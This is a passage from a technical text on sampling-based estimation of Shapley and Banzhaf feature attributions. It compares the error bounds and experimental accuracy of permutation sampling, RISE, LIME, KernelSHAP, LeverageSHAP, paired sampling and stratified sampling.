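More updates per evaluation do not always mean a smaller error, because SVARM, like mask averaging, averages whole scores instead of changes. Its variance is at most

$$\frac{2H}{m - 2d}\left(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2\right)$$

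where σ₊ and σ₋ are the standard deviations of the scores with the feature visible and hidden. The variance of permutation sampling is about dσ²/m, where σ is the standard deviation of the change in score. With 50 features, a large budget and scores that vary by 0.2, SVARM's bound is about 0.72/m. Permutation sampling beats that whenever σ is below 0.12, which is not a demanding condition when 50 features share a total effect of 1.

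In the experiments, plain SVARM was usually less accurate than the stratified version, which takes each mean over subsets of a single size, so its means vary less. On three explanation tasks with 14 features (film reviews, images and census records), a stratified version that never repeats a subset performed about as well as KernelSHAP, a regression method, and both did better than all the other methods. The comparison required exact values, which limited these tasks to 14 features, so the results are weak evidence about inputs with hundreds of features.

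### The square-root law

Suppose a single draw has variance σ². The variances of independent draws add up, so the sum of n draws has variance nσ² and their mean has variance σ²/n. The typical size of the error, called the standard error, is the square root of that:

$$\text{standard error} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Halving the error takes four times as many draws, and one more correct decimal place takes a hundred times as many. In the film-review example, A's contribution in a random order is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so σ is 0.5. The standard error is 0.25 after four orders, 0.05 after 100 and 0.005 after 10,000. The estimate of 0.75 in the table above was off by one standard error.

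Štrumbelj and Kononenko work out the worst case for a score between 0 and 1, in which σ² is 1. It then takes about 65,000 draws per feature to be 99% sure that an attribution is within 0.01 of its exact value, regardless of how many features there are.

In practice, the variances were much lower than in the worst case. Across 23 data sets, the largest variance for any feature was 0.44. In a heart arrhythmia data set with 279 features, the average variance was only about 0.001, even for the model that was hardest to explain. The number of draws needed is proportional to the variance, so about 19,000 draws would be enough for the entire explanation, compared with 18 million in the worst case. In tests on small data sets with known exact values, about 1,000 draws per feature gave a reasonably low error, and with more than 10,000, all the estimates were very close to the exact values.

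The variances of all the features together added up to between 0.14 and 1.62 in every data set, whether it had four features or 279. A simple argument suggests why the total does not grow. Suppose the score rises from 0 to 1 as features appear and never falls. The changes within one order are then positive numbers that add up to 1, so their squares add up to at most 1, and so do the variances. The average variance per feature is therefore at most 1/d. Since m evaluations pay for about m/d orders, the mean squared error is at most about

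$$\frac{1/d}{m/d} = \frac{1}{m}$$

With 10,000 evaluations in total, the typical error is at most about 0.01 for any number of features. Mask averaging has a similar error bound. For scores no larger than 1 and masks drawn in proportion to the weights, *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) bounds the variance of a single feature's estimate by 4/m, where m is the number of masks. The standard error is therefore at most 0.02 with 10,000 masks. For the joint effect of a pair of features, the variance bound is four times as high.

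### Dividing by the actual count

In the example with four masks, RISE's formula gave A an average score of 1.5, although no score exceeded 1. A was visible in three masks, but the formula divided by the expected number, 2. Such errors shrink as the number of masks grows, but they can still make up most of the noise.

An extreme case is a model that returns 0.6 for every input. With 1,000 masks and p = 1/2, the formula divides by 500, so a feature visible in 516 masks gets 0.619 and one visible in 484 gets 0.581. The resulting importance map shows only how often the masks revealed each feature. Dividing by each feature's actual count instead gives 0.6 everywhere.

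To find the size of the effect in general, let μ and s² be the mean and variance of the score when feature i is visible. Each mask contributes its score if the feature is visible and 0 otherwise. This contribution has mean pμ and mean square p(s² + μ²), so its variance is p(s² + μ²) − p²μ². Averaging over m masks divides the variance by m, and dividing the estimate by p divides the variance by p²:

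$$\text{Var}(\hat{a}_i) = \frac{s^2}{pm} + \frac{\mu^2(1-p)}{pm}$$

The first term comes from variation in the scores. The second comes from the random number of masks in which the feature is visible, and dividing by the actual count removes nearly all of it. With μ = 0.6, s = 0.2, p = 1/2 and 1,000 masks, the standard error is 0.021 with the expected count and 0.009 with the actual one. Reaching 0.009 with the expected count would take 5.5 times as many masks. The extra error from using the expected count is larger when masks hide most of the input, because the second term is nine times as large at p = 0.1 as at p = 0.5.

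This noise also affects rankings, because each feature has its own random count. Petsiuk and colleagues report that some of their maps highlight the right features but still contain background noise, which they attribute partly to using only a sample of masks. Dividing by the expected count may also have contributed. The formula above applies only approximately to RISE, because RISE smooths its masks so that pixels can be partly visible.

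The difference of means has the same problem if the explainer divides by expected counts instead of actual ones. With p = 1/2, an average score of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the variance is about 1.6/m with expected counts and 0.16/m with actual counts. Liu and colleagues give the formula with actual counts, so adding a constant to every score leaves the estimates unchanged, and the error depends on the spread of the scores but not on their overall level.

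### A guarantee for all features at once

The standard error describes a typical error, and calculating it requires σ, which is usually unknown. A common shortcut is to estimate σ from the draws and assume that the errors follow a normal distribution, as Castro and colleagues did. In *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013) object that this assumption is exact only for an infinite number of draws. For a finite number, the resulting mistake can be any size unless something is known about the distribution. Suppose a feature changes the score in only one order in 1,000. An explainer that draws 100 orders will miss that order about 90% of the time. It will then estimate both the attribution and σ as 0 and report an error of 0.

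Maleki and colleagues replace the assumption with inequalities that hold for any number of draws. If the variance is known, Chebyshev's inequality says that σ²/(δε²) draws keep the error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. If only the range r of the changes is known, meaning the distance between the smallest and largest possible change, Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$n \ge \frac{r^2}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

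An explainer needs more draws when it assumes less. The numbers of draws below are for a single feature, an error of 0.05 and 95% confidence.

| What the explainer assumes | Draws needed |
|---|---|
| Errors follow a normal distribution and σ is 0.1 | 16 |
| σ is 0.1 (Chebyshev) | 80 |
| Changes lie between −1 and 1 (Hoeffding) | 2,952 |

An explanation contains many attributions, and a user may want all of them to be accurate at the same time. The probability that at least one of d estimates fails is at most the sum of their separate probabilities of failure. It is therefore enough to allow each a probability of δ/d. For scores between 0 and 1, a feature can change the score by anything from −1 to 1, so r = 2 and the requirement becomes

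$$n \ge \frac{2}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2d}{\delta}$$

With 50 features, an explainer needs about 6,100 random orders to keep the error within 0.05 for all features at once with 95% confidence. Each order takes 50 evaluations, so the total is about 304,000, compared with about 10^15 subsets. Because d appears only inside the logarithm, doubling the number of features adds only about 555 orders. With 3,000 features, the explainer needs about 9,400 orders, but each takes 3,000 evaluations, so the total rises to about 28 million.

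The number of orders needed also depends on how the user measures the error. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019) uses the same argument but limits the combined error, the square root of the sum of the squared errors. Keeping this error below 0.05 takes d times as many orders, or about 304,000 for 50 features.

Hoeffding's inequality holds even for the worst possible model, so actual errors are usually much smaller than its bound. If revealing a feature never lowers the score, each change lies between 0 and 1. Its square is then no larger than the change itself, so the variance is no larger than the feature's Shapley value. A feature with a value of 0.02 would have a standard error of at most 0.002 after 6,100 orders, far below the guaranteed 0.05. Maleki and colleagues prove a similar bound for features whose value is small compared with the range of their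 changes, but it contains unspecified constants, so it can't be used to calculate how many draws are needed.

If 50 attributions add up to 1, an error of 0.05 is more than twice the average attribution. Reducing the error to 0.005 would take 100 times as many evaluations, or about 30 million.

### Why smaller features need more samples

Dividing an input into smaller features makes each one's effect smaller, while the sampling error may stay the same. A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that all d features have the same effect, 1/d, and that the explainer uses the difference of means with m independent masks, each showing every feature with probability one half. About m/2 masks show a given feature and m/2 hide it. If the scores in both groups have standard deviation σ, the variance of the difference is

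$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m/2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{m/2} = \frac{4\sigma^2}{m}$$

The standard error is therefore 2σ/√m, and the ratio of the effect to the error, called the signal-to-noise ratio, is

$$\frac{1/d}{2\sigma/\sqrt{m}} = \frac{\sqrt{m}}{2\sigma d}$$

The number of masks needed depends on σ. If the score is additive, meaning it is the fraction of features visible, σ shrinks as the features get smaller. Each feature adds 1/d or nothing with equal probability, contributing a variance of 1/(4d²), so all d features together give σ = 1/(2√d). The ratio becomes √(m/d), so the number of masks has to grow in proportion to d.

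If σ stays the same when the features get smaller, the number of masks has to grow with the square of d. σ can stay the same when the score depends mainly on particular combinations of features, or when the model's output varies erratically on masked inputs. The table shows the number of masks needed for a ratio of 5.

| Features d | Additive score | σ fixed at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 400 | about 1,000 |
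| 49 | about 1,200 | about 9,600 |
| 3,000 | 75,000 | 36 million |

These figures are only illustrative. In a real model, the effects are never all equal, and σ would probably shrink somewhat as the features get smaller. If the goal is only to find the most important features, a lower ratio is acceptable for the rest.

Permutation sampling, by contrast, needs only one order when scores are additive, because each feature's credit is the same in every order. It loses this advantage when features can replace one another. In the model where any one visible feature is enough for a score of 1, each order gives the full credit to whichever feature comes first. With 49 features, reaching a ratio of 5 takes 1,200 orders, or about 58,000 evaluations, and here too the number of evaluations grows with the square of d.

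Petsiuk and colleagues give a related reason for building their masks from a coarse grid instead of single pixels. Masking pixels independently would create 2^(H×W) possible masks for an image of H by W pixels, and they argue that a larger space needs more samples. Using a coarse grid is good advice, but coarse features need fewer samples because each has a larger effect, not because there are fewer possible masks.

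In the fixed-σ calculation, a feature with an effect of 0.1 needs 400 masks for a ratio of 5, whether the input has 49 features or 3,000. If the explainer splits that feature into ten equal parts, each with an effect of 0.01, it needs 40,000 masks.

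## Fitting a linear model to sampled subsets

Each sampled mask and its score can also serve as one row of data for a regression. The d zeros and ones of the mask are the inputs, and the score is the outcome. The explainer fits a linear surrogate, which predicts the score of a subset S as

$$u(S) = \beta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \beta_i$$

and uses the coefficient β_i as the attribution of feature i. Weighted least squares chooses the coefficients that minimise

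$$\sum_k w(S_k)\,\left[u(S_k) - v(S_k)\right]^2$$

where w sets how much each mask counts. What the coefficients estimate depends on the weights and on how the explainer draws the masks. LIME and KernelSHAP, the two best-known methods of this kind, differ mainly in those choices.

### LIME's proximity weights

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in 2016. It draws random masks, runs the model on each masked input and fits a linear model in which inputs close to the original count more. If D is the distance between a masked input and the original, the weight is

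$$w(S) = e^{-D^2/\sigma^2}$$

The kernel width σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. LIME can limit the number of features with non-zero coefficients, which keeps the explanation short.

The width affects what LIME estimates, as a simple version of the method shows. Suppose that all masks are equally likely and that D is the Euclidean distance between a mask and the mask of all ones. D² is then the number of hidden features, so each hidden feature multiplies the weight by the same factor, $e^{-1/\sigma^2}$. Over all subsets, this weighting is equivalent to an unweighted fit in which each feature is visible independently with probability

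$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1/\sigma^2}}$$

When the inputs of a regression are independent, each coefficient is a difference of means. LIME's coefficient for feature i is therefore the average effect of revealing i when each of the other features is visible with probability p. The film-review model, which scores 1 if A or B is visible, gives these coefficients:

| Kernel width σ | Probability p | A | B | C |
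|---|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |

LIME estimates the Banzhaf value when its kernel is very wide, but as the kernel narrows it approaches hiding one feature at a time, which misses both A and B. Drawing more masks would not change these results, since the table already uses all eight subsets. Sarpong and Commey classify LIME as a method whose results depend on which masked inputs count as local.

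### KernelSHAP's weights

Lundberg and Lee introduced KernelSHAP in 2017. It uses the same kind of regression, but with weights that make the coefficients Shapley values. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, write the weight of a subset with s visible features as

$$\mu(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{s}\, s\,(d-s)}$$

The formula gives infinite weight to the fully hidden and fully visible inputs, so the surrogate has to match both scores exactly. This fixes the intercept at the score of the fully hidden input and imposes a constraint on the attributions:

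$$\beta_0 = v(\emptyset), \qquad \sum_i \beta_i = v(D) - v(\emptyset)$$

Charnes, Golany, Keane and Rousseau proved in 1988 that such a fit over all subsets returns the exact Shapley values. The earlier calculation for a single changed subset helps explain why. In that calculation, a higher v(S) raised the Shapley values of the features inside S and lowered those of the features outside. If S contains i but not j, the two effects add up, and the weight of v(S) in the difference between their Shapley values is

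$$\frac{1}{s\binom{d}{s}} + \frac{1}{(d-s)\binom{d}{s}} = \frac{d}{\binom{d}{s}\,s\,(d-s)}$$

which is μ(S) multiplied by d/(d − 1). Solving the least-squares equations gives the same expression for the difference between two coefficients. The coefficients and the Shapley values therefore have the same differences. The constraint also gives them the same total, so they must be equal.

In the film-review example, d is 3 and all six intermediate subsets have a weight of 1/3. Let a, b and c be the three attributions. The fully hidden input scores 0 and the intact input scores 1, so a + b + c = 1. The fit minimises

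$$(a-1)^2 + (b-1)^2 + c^2 + (a+b-1)^2 + (a+c-1)^2 + (b+c-1)^2$$

The constraint turns the last three terms into c², b² and a², which leaves

$$(a-1)^2 + a^2 + (b-1)^2 + b^2 + 2c^2$$

The parts in a and b are smallest when a and b are both 0.5, and the part in c is smallest when c is 0. These values also add up to 1, so they are the solution. They match the Shapley values found earlier.

| Visible features | Actual score | Fitted score |
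|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| A, B | 1 | 1 |
| A, C | 1 | 0.5 |
| B, C | 1 | 0.5 |

The surrogate is wrong by 0.5 on four of the six subsets, yet its coefficients are exactly right, so a poor fit doesn't show that the attributions are wrong. Attributions can also be wrong when the fit is perfect. If the explainer had sampled only {A} and {A, C}, which both score 1, attributions of 1, 0 and 0 to A, B and C would have fitted both scores perfectly but given B no credit.

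In practice, KernelSHAP draws subsets with probability proportional to μ(S) and gives each draw equal weight in the fit. Weighting the draws by μ(S) as well would count the weights twice.

### The minimum number of samples

The regression has d unknown attributions, but the constraint determines one of them from the others, so the fit needs at least d − 1 masks that each add new information. Evaluating the fully hidden and fully visible inputs as well brings the minimum to d + 1 evaluations. With fewer, infinitely many sets of attributions fit the scores equally well, and the result depends on which one the software returns. A common choice is the set closest to equal shares for all features.

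This minimum is enough when the score is additive, meaning each feature adds a fixed amount regardless of which other features are visible. The surrogate then has the same form as the model, and the regression recovers every attribution exactly. With 49 features, that takes 50 evaluations, while averaging over random masks would need about 1,200 to reach the signal-to-noise ratio of 5 used earlier.

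Most models are only partly additive. Their scores can be split into an additive part and a remainder:

$$v(S) = v(\emptyset) + \sum_{i \in S} c_i + r(S)$$

For a given set of masks, the estimates are a linear function of the scores. The regression therefore recovers the additive part exactly, and all the sampling error comes from the remainder r(S). If the remainder is small, the estimates become accurate soon after the regression has enough rows.

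Having barely enough rows is risky, however, because random masks may cover some combinations of features several times and others hardly at all. The regression then estimates some attributions from small differences between scores, which magnifies the effect of the remainder.

### Unbiased KernelSHAP

To solve the regression, KernelSHAP computes two averages over its n sampled masks, with each mask written as a column z of zeros and ones:

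$$\hat{A} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_k z_k z_k^\top, \qquad \hat{b} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_k z_k\left(v(z_k) - v(\emptyset)\right)$$

The matrix records how often each pair of features was visible together. The vector records the average score, measured from the fully hidden input, with zero counted whenever the feature was hidden. With **1** as a column of ones, the attributions are

$$\hat\beta = \hat A^{-1}\left(\hat b - \mathbf{1}\,\frac{\mathbf{1}^\top \hat A^{-1}\hat b - v(D) + v(\emptyset)}{\mathbf{1}^\top \hat A^{-1}\mathbf{1}}\right)$$

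Covert and Lee point out that the matrix can be calculated exactly, because the probability of drawing each mask is known. Each feature is visible in half of the masks on average, and the chance that two given features are visible together depends only on d. For three features, that chance is 1/6. The method that uses the exact matrix, called unbiased KernelSHAP, is provably unbiased. Nobody has proved that the original is unbiased, because it estimates its matrix and vector from the same random draws.

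The unbiased version nevertheless performed much worse in their tests. They counted how many samples each method needed to reach the same squared error on 100 predictions from each of four data sets. The unbiased version needed 24 to 36 times as many samples as the original on three of them, and about 1,270 times as many on the fourth, a set of German credit records. In a separate test with 250 repeated runs, the original's bias was negligible.

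The reason is similar to the problem with RISE's expected counts. Suppose A and B happen to be visible together more often than expected. This changes both entries in the vector, and the original method corrects for it because its matrix records the same coincidence. The unbiased version divides by the expected frequencies instead, so the coincidence remains in the estimate as noise. Even for a perfectly additive model, the unbiased version generally has some sampling error at any finite number of samples.

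### Sampling by leverage

KernelSHAP's choice of sampling probabilities is a heuristic. Subsets with large weights matter more to the fit, so sampling them more often seems sensible. Statisticians have a more precise measure of a row's importance, called leverage. For a data matrix X, the leverage of row x_k is

$$\ell_k = x_k\,(X^\top X)^{+}\,x_k^\top$$

where the plus sign denotes a pseudo-inverse, which is the ordinary inverse when one exists. Leverage is the amount by which a row's fitted value rises when its own outcome rises by one. It lies between 0 and 1. A row has a leverage of 1 if it is the only source of information about some combination of coefficients, because the fit must then pass through it exactly. A row with many near-duplicates has a leverage close to 0.

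Calculating leverage for 2^d rows would normally be hopeless. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, found a simple formula for the KernelSHAP regression once the constraint has removed one unknown:

$$\ell_S = \binom{d}{s}^{-1}$$

Because the total is fixed, a mask gives information only about differences between features, and how much it gives depends on how far its entries are from their average. The squared length of that deviation is s(d − s)/d, which is largest when half the features are visible. The weight μ(S) has the same factor s(d − s) in its denominator, so the two cancel, leaving only the number of subsets of that size in the denominator.

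Each subset size therefore has the same total leverage. LeverageSHAP, Musco and Witter's method, picks a size between 1 and d − 1 with equal probability and then a random subset of that size. KernelSHAP picks size s with probability proportional to 1/(s(d − s)), which favours very small and very large subsets. For 50 features, the probabilities are:

| Number of visible features | KernelSHAP | LeverageSHAP |
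|---|---|---|
| 1 or 49 | 22.8% | 4.1% |
| 2 or 48 | 11.6% | 4.1% |
| 25 | 0.9% | 2.0% |

LeverageSHAP still estimates Shapley values, because it divides each row's weight μ(S) by the probability of sampling that row. A subset gets less weight in the fit if LeverageSHAP samples it more often than KernelSHAP does.

Musco and Witter compared LeverageSHAP with the optimised KernelSHAP in the shap library on eight tabular data sets, using tree models for which exact Shapley values are available. On average, LeverageSHAP's relative squared error was about half that of KernelSHAP. With ten evaluations per feature, the median error on a data set about crime in US communities was 0.009 for LeverageSHAP and 0.016 for KernelSHAP. Both programs avoid repeated subsets and evaluate each subset together with its complement, so these refinements do not explain the difference.

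### Guarantees for regression estimates

Chen, Seshadri and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values*, proved a guarantee that covers both sampling rules. Let ε be the largest acceptable combined error, as defined earlier, and let δ be the acceptable probability of exceeding it. For a regression, it is enough to use

$$m = O\!\left(\frac{\gamma}{\delta\,\epsilon^2} + \eta\,\log\frac{d}{\delta}\right)$$

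samples, where the O hides a constant factor.

The first term is the square-root law. The quantity γ measures how much of the scores the best linear surrogate fails to reproduce, so it is zero for an additive model. The second term is a minimum that applies however large an error the user accepts. It ensures that the sample contains enough information about every attribution. Here η is the largest ratio of a subset's leverage to its probability of being sampled.

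For leverage sampling, η is d − 1. For KernelSHAP's weights it is at most

$$\frac{d}{2}\left(1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac{1}{d-1}\right)$$

which grows like d log d. Apart from the dependence on δ, the minimum is therefore of order d log d for leverage sampling and d log² d for kernel weights. The extra logarithm makes a modest difference. The bound on η is 2.3 times as large for kernel weights as for leverage with 50 features, and 4.3 times as large with 3,000.

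The guarantee for unbiased KernelSHAP has no minimum term, but its γ is calculated from the scores rather than from what the surrogate fails to reproduce. This γ is usually much larger, which matches Covert and Lee's results.

KernelSHAP can have a smaller γ than leverage sampling when the surrogate's errors are concentrated on very small and very large subsets, because it samples those subsets more often. Chen and colleagues constructed such a model, for which leverage sampling has a mean squared error larger by a factor of order d/log d. In the opposite case, KernelSHAP is worse by at most a factor of order log d. They also propose a compromise that samples subsets with probabilities proportional to the geometric mean of those used by the two methods. Its bound is at most a constant factor worse than the bound for leverage sampling, and can be better by a factor of order √d. It is an open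 question whether either alternative to leverage sampling benefits neural networks and other practical models.

Users can't calculate a sample count from the guarantee because the theorem doesn't specify the constant factor, and calculating γ exactly would require scoring every subset, which would make sampling unnecessary. However, Chen and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb for estimating the error from the samples. The guarantee is also conservative about confidence, since raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% multiplies the first term by five.

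### When the leading error dominates

A formula for the typical error is more useful for comparing methods than an upper bound. For regression, the leading term of the expected squared error, summed over all features, is γ/m. The formula omits smaller terms, which matter when there are few samples. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for regression and for representative estimators based on averaging, these terms become small relative to the leading term once m is of order d times a power of log d.

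Their analysis treats these estimators as variations on one method. Each uses a surrogate, explicitly or implicitly, and the leading term of the estimator's error depends on the sampling probabilities and on how far the surrogate is from the true scores. Unbiased KernelSHAP in effect uses a surrogate that is zero everywhere, while KernelSHAP uses a linear one. Richer surrogates can reduce the error further.

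In the film-review example, suppose an explainer draws m subsets at random from the six intermediate ones, with repeats allowed.

| Method | Expected squared error, all features together |
|---|---|
| Unbiased KernelSHAP | 4.8/m |
| Unbiased KernelSHAP, after subtracting an equal share for each visible feature | 1.2/m |
| KernelSHAP (leading term) | 1/m |

Subtracting equal shares means using a surrogate in which every feature has the same effect. It removes most of the noise here, and Chen and colleagues found that it also improved the unbiased method on real data.

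Regression can still be less accurate than permutation sampling. A linear surrogate fits badly in the model where any one visible feature is enough for a score of 1. With 50 features and 10,000 evaluations, each exact attribution is 0.02. To leading order, the regression estimates have a standard error of about 0.019 with leverage sampling and 0.017 with kernel weights, compared with about 0.010 for permutation sampling. On the eight tabular data sets, however, Musco and Witter found LeverageSHAP consistently more accurate than permutation sampling, which suggests that those models were much closer to additive.

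### Tests against exact values

Chen and colleagues tested regression and direct averaging, the approach behind unbiased KernelSHAP, on eight tabular data sets with up to 101 features. Like Musco and Witter, they used only tree models. When they used leverage sampling and allowed repeated subsets, regression's median squared error was 9 to 150 times smaller than that of direct averaging on seven of the data sets. The gap was far larger on the eighth, which has only four features.

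The choice of sampling probabilities mattered less. On the four larger data sets, regression had a 40% to 46% lower error with leverage sampling than with kernel weights. Regression with leverage sampling did not always beat the shap library's KernelSHAP, which includes further optimisations. With 50,000 masks, it had a lower error than KernelSHAP on the crime data (0.0005 compared with 0.0008) but a higher error on a health survey (0.0015 compared with 0.0006).

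The image tests were much harder. Chen and colleagues explained predictions for ten images each from MNIST (handwritten digits with 784 pixels) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs with 3,072 pixel values), treating every value as a separate feature. The table gives the median relative squared error. Assigning zero to every feature would give an error of 1.

| Data and number of masks | Direct averaging | Regression | KernelSHAP in the shap library |
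|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 500 | 26,680 | 0.061 | 131 |
| MNIST, 1,000 | 8,491 | 0.059 | 1.8 |
| MNIST, 10,000 | 239 | 0.049 | 0.080 |
| MNIST, 100,000 | 10.6 | 0.031 | 0.007 |
| CIFAR-10, 500 | 1,476 | 1.5 | about 111,000 |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | 936 | 2.0 | about 115,000 |
| CIFAR-10, 10,000 | 103 | 10.4 | 28.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 100,000 | 10.7 | 0.43 | 1.05 |

On CIFAR-10, no method did better than assigning zero to every feature until 100,000 masks, and then only regression did. Regression's error also rose between 500 and 10,000 masks before falling. The minimum sample size probably explains this. The masks came in complementary pairs, and both masks in a pair give the regression the same information about differences between features, so 10,000 masks supplied only 5,000 useful rows for 3,071 unknowns. A standard approximation for regression on random data makes the error proportional to k/(n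 − k − 1), with n rows and k unknowns. It predicts a 24-fold drop between 5,000 and 50,000 rows, which matches the measured drop. With fewer rows than unknowns, the software chose the solution closest to equal shares, which kept the errors smaller.

With 100,000 masks on CIFAR-10, regression also took longer, at about 50 minutes compared with 31 for the library and 5 for direct averaging. Solving the regression takes time proportional to md², which matters when d is large and the model being explained is fast.

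Neither method ranked pixels more accurately on both datasets. With 100,000 masks on MNIST, the Spearman correlation with the exact ranking was 0.996 for the library and 0.767 for regression. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.540 for the library and 0.662 for regression. Chen and colleagues suggest that the library may have done well on MNIST because it starts with the smallest and largest subsets. They also caution that many pixels have values near zero, so tiny errors can change the ranking a lot.

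One method can have a better rank correlation than another but a worse squared error. With 500 masks on MNIST, the library's ranking had a correlation of 0.959 with the exact ranking, but the library's squared error was 131. Regression had a squared error of 0.061 but a correlation of 0.737.

Deletion curves barely reflected these differences. With 100,000 masks on MNIST, the area under the curve was between 0.756 and 0.762 for all three methods, although their squared errors ranged from 0.007 to 10.6. On CIFAR-10, direct averaging had the largest error but the best (lowest) deletion score, 0.521, compared with 0.679 for regression and 0.685 for the library. The other two methods did better on the insertion curve. Both curves covered only the 100 highest-ranked features, about 3% of the CIFAR-10 input, so they were a poor test of the accuracy of the remaining attributions.

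## Reducing error without more evaluations

For a fixed number of evaluations, the error depends on which subsets the explainer evaluates and how it combines their scores. Evaluating subsets in complementary pairs or spreading them more evenly usually reduces the error. A surrogate that can represent interactions between features reduces it further, but fitting the surrogate takes additional computing time.

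### Paired sampling and the odd part of the score

Paired sampling evaluates each sampled subset S together with its complement S^c, which contains the features that S leaves out. Any score function is the sum of an odd part and an even part:

$$v_{\text{odd}}(S) = \frac{v(S) - v(S^c)}{2}, \qquad v_{\text{even}}(S) = \frac{v(S) + v(S^c)}{2}$$

Swapping the visible and hidden features reverses the sign of the odd part and leaves the even part unchanged. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) explains that pairing works because Shapley values depend only on the odd part.

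The proof takes a few lines. Take any subset S that lacks feature i, and let T be the complement of S ∪ {i}. T also lacks i, and T ∪ {i} is the complement of S. Since the even part has the same value on a subset and its complement,

$$v_{\text{even}}(T \cup \{i\}) - v_{\text{even}}(T) = v_{\text{even}}(S) - v_{\text{even}}(S \cup \{i\})$$

The difference for T is therefore minus the difference for S. Both differences have the same weight in the Shapley formula, because S has s features, T has d − 1 − s, and the binomial coefficients for these sizes are equal. The terms cancel in pairs, so the even part adds nothing to any Shapley value. The same argument works for the Banzhaf value, which weights all subsets equally.

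In the film-review model, which scores 1 if A or B is visible, the split looks like this:

| Subset and complement | Scores | Odd part of the first subset | Even part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C / none | 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A, B / C | 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A, C / B | 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B, C / A | 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |

The even part averages 0.75 and has no effect on the exact attributions, but in a sample without pairs it does not cancel and adds noise.

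Pairing each subset with its complement removes this noise from a regression. Suppose that on subset S the surrogate's error is x in the odd part and y in the even part. Its total error is then x + y on S and y − x on the complement, and their squares sum to 2x² + 2y². This sum has no xy term, so the regression fits the two parts separately and the even part does not affect the attributions.

The odd part in the table is also additive. It equals −0.5, plus 0.5 if A is visible, plus 0.5 if B is visible, so a linear surrogate can match it exactly. The odd part of any interaction between two features is additive in the same way. If an interaction adds c to the score only when A and B are both visible, its odd part is c/2 when both are visible, −c/2 when both are hidden and 0 otherwise. This equals c/2 for each visible feature, minus c/2.

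Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) proved in *Shapley Values* that paired estimates are exact whenever no interaction involves more than two features. KernelSHAP then needs any d − 1 pairs that each add new information, plus the fully hidden and fully visible inputs, for a total of 2d evaluations. Permutation sampling needs one order and its reverse, which also takes 2d evaluations. In the film-review example, the order A, B, C gives full credit to A, and the reverse gives full credit to B. Their average gives the exact Shapley values of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

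Permutation sampling has another advantage when a model is a sum of parts that share no features. A single feature order is enough to make the estimates within each part add up to the correct total. In an example with five features, two formed a part with no interactions beyond pairwise ones, and one order with its reverse gave the exact values of both. One of these values was −0.815, which paired KernelSHAP estimated as −0.859 after 100 random draws.

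Interactions among three or more features leave some sampling error, but the theorem on odd and even parts still applies. In *PolySHAP*, Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) proved that paired KernelSHAP gives exactly the same attributions as a paired regression with an extra term for every pair of features. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues extended this to higher orders. With pairing, a surrogate with interactions of up to three features gives the same attributions as one with interactions of up to four, and the same holds for every odd number and the even number after it.

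### When pairing is worth half the independent draws

The main objection to pairing is that m evaluations provide only m/2 independent draws. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that pairing never increases KernelSHAP's variance for large samples, but they compare n pairs with n single subsets, which need only half as many evaluations. The theorem therefore doesn't show which method is better for the same number of evaluations.

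A short calculation does. Split what the best linear surrogate fails to reproduce into its odd and even parts, and let O and E be their contributions to the variance. To leading order, the variance of an attribution is

$$\frac{O + E}{m} \;\text{ without pairing}, \qquad \frac{O}{m/2} = \frac{2O}{m} \;\text{ with pairing}$$

Pairing therefore helps when E is larger than O. In the film-review model O is zero, so pairing removes all the sampling error. In the model where any one of 50 features is enough for a score of 1, pairing lowers the standard error of regression with leverage sampling only from about 0.019 to 0.016 at 10,000 evaluations. It lowers the variance of permutation sampling by only 2% there, because reversing an order gives the full credit to another feature, much as a new random order would.

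For methods that average scores directly, *Adalina* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) derives the exact condition under which pairing each subset with its complement reduces error for the same number of evaluations. Pairing always helps if the score never changes sign, as with a probability, but it can hurt if the score takes both signs. The worst case is a purely odd score, where the complement's score is the negative of the subset's. Evaluating the complement then adds no information, and the mean squared error is double that of unpaired sampling.

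Part of the gain for probabilities comes from removing any constant added to every score, which pairing cancels because a constant is an even function. Subtracting the average score also removes this constant without pairing, and Li and colleagues' algorithm estimates that average from the same samples. After the subtraction, whether pairing still helps depends mainly on how the scores of a subset and its complement vary together.

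Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues tested the objection on models with 14 to 101 features, using budgets of 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 evaluations. Paired samples gave lower errors throughout, but these budgets were far above the minimum. The lost rows matter more close to the minimum, as in the CIFAR-10 test described earlier.

### Stratifying by subset size

Random draws may by chance include too many small subsets and too few large ones. Stratified sampling fixes the number of draws from each subset size in advance. Pollmann and Staudacher (2026), in *On Importance Sampling and Multilinear Extensions for Approximating Shapley Values*, explain why this cannot increase the variance of the estimate if each size gets draws in proportion to its weight. The variance of a single draw is the average variance within each size plus the variance between the averages for each size, and proportional allocation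 removes the second part from the variance of the estimate.

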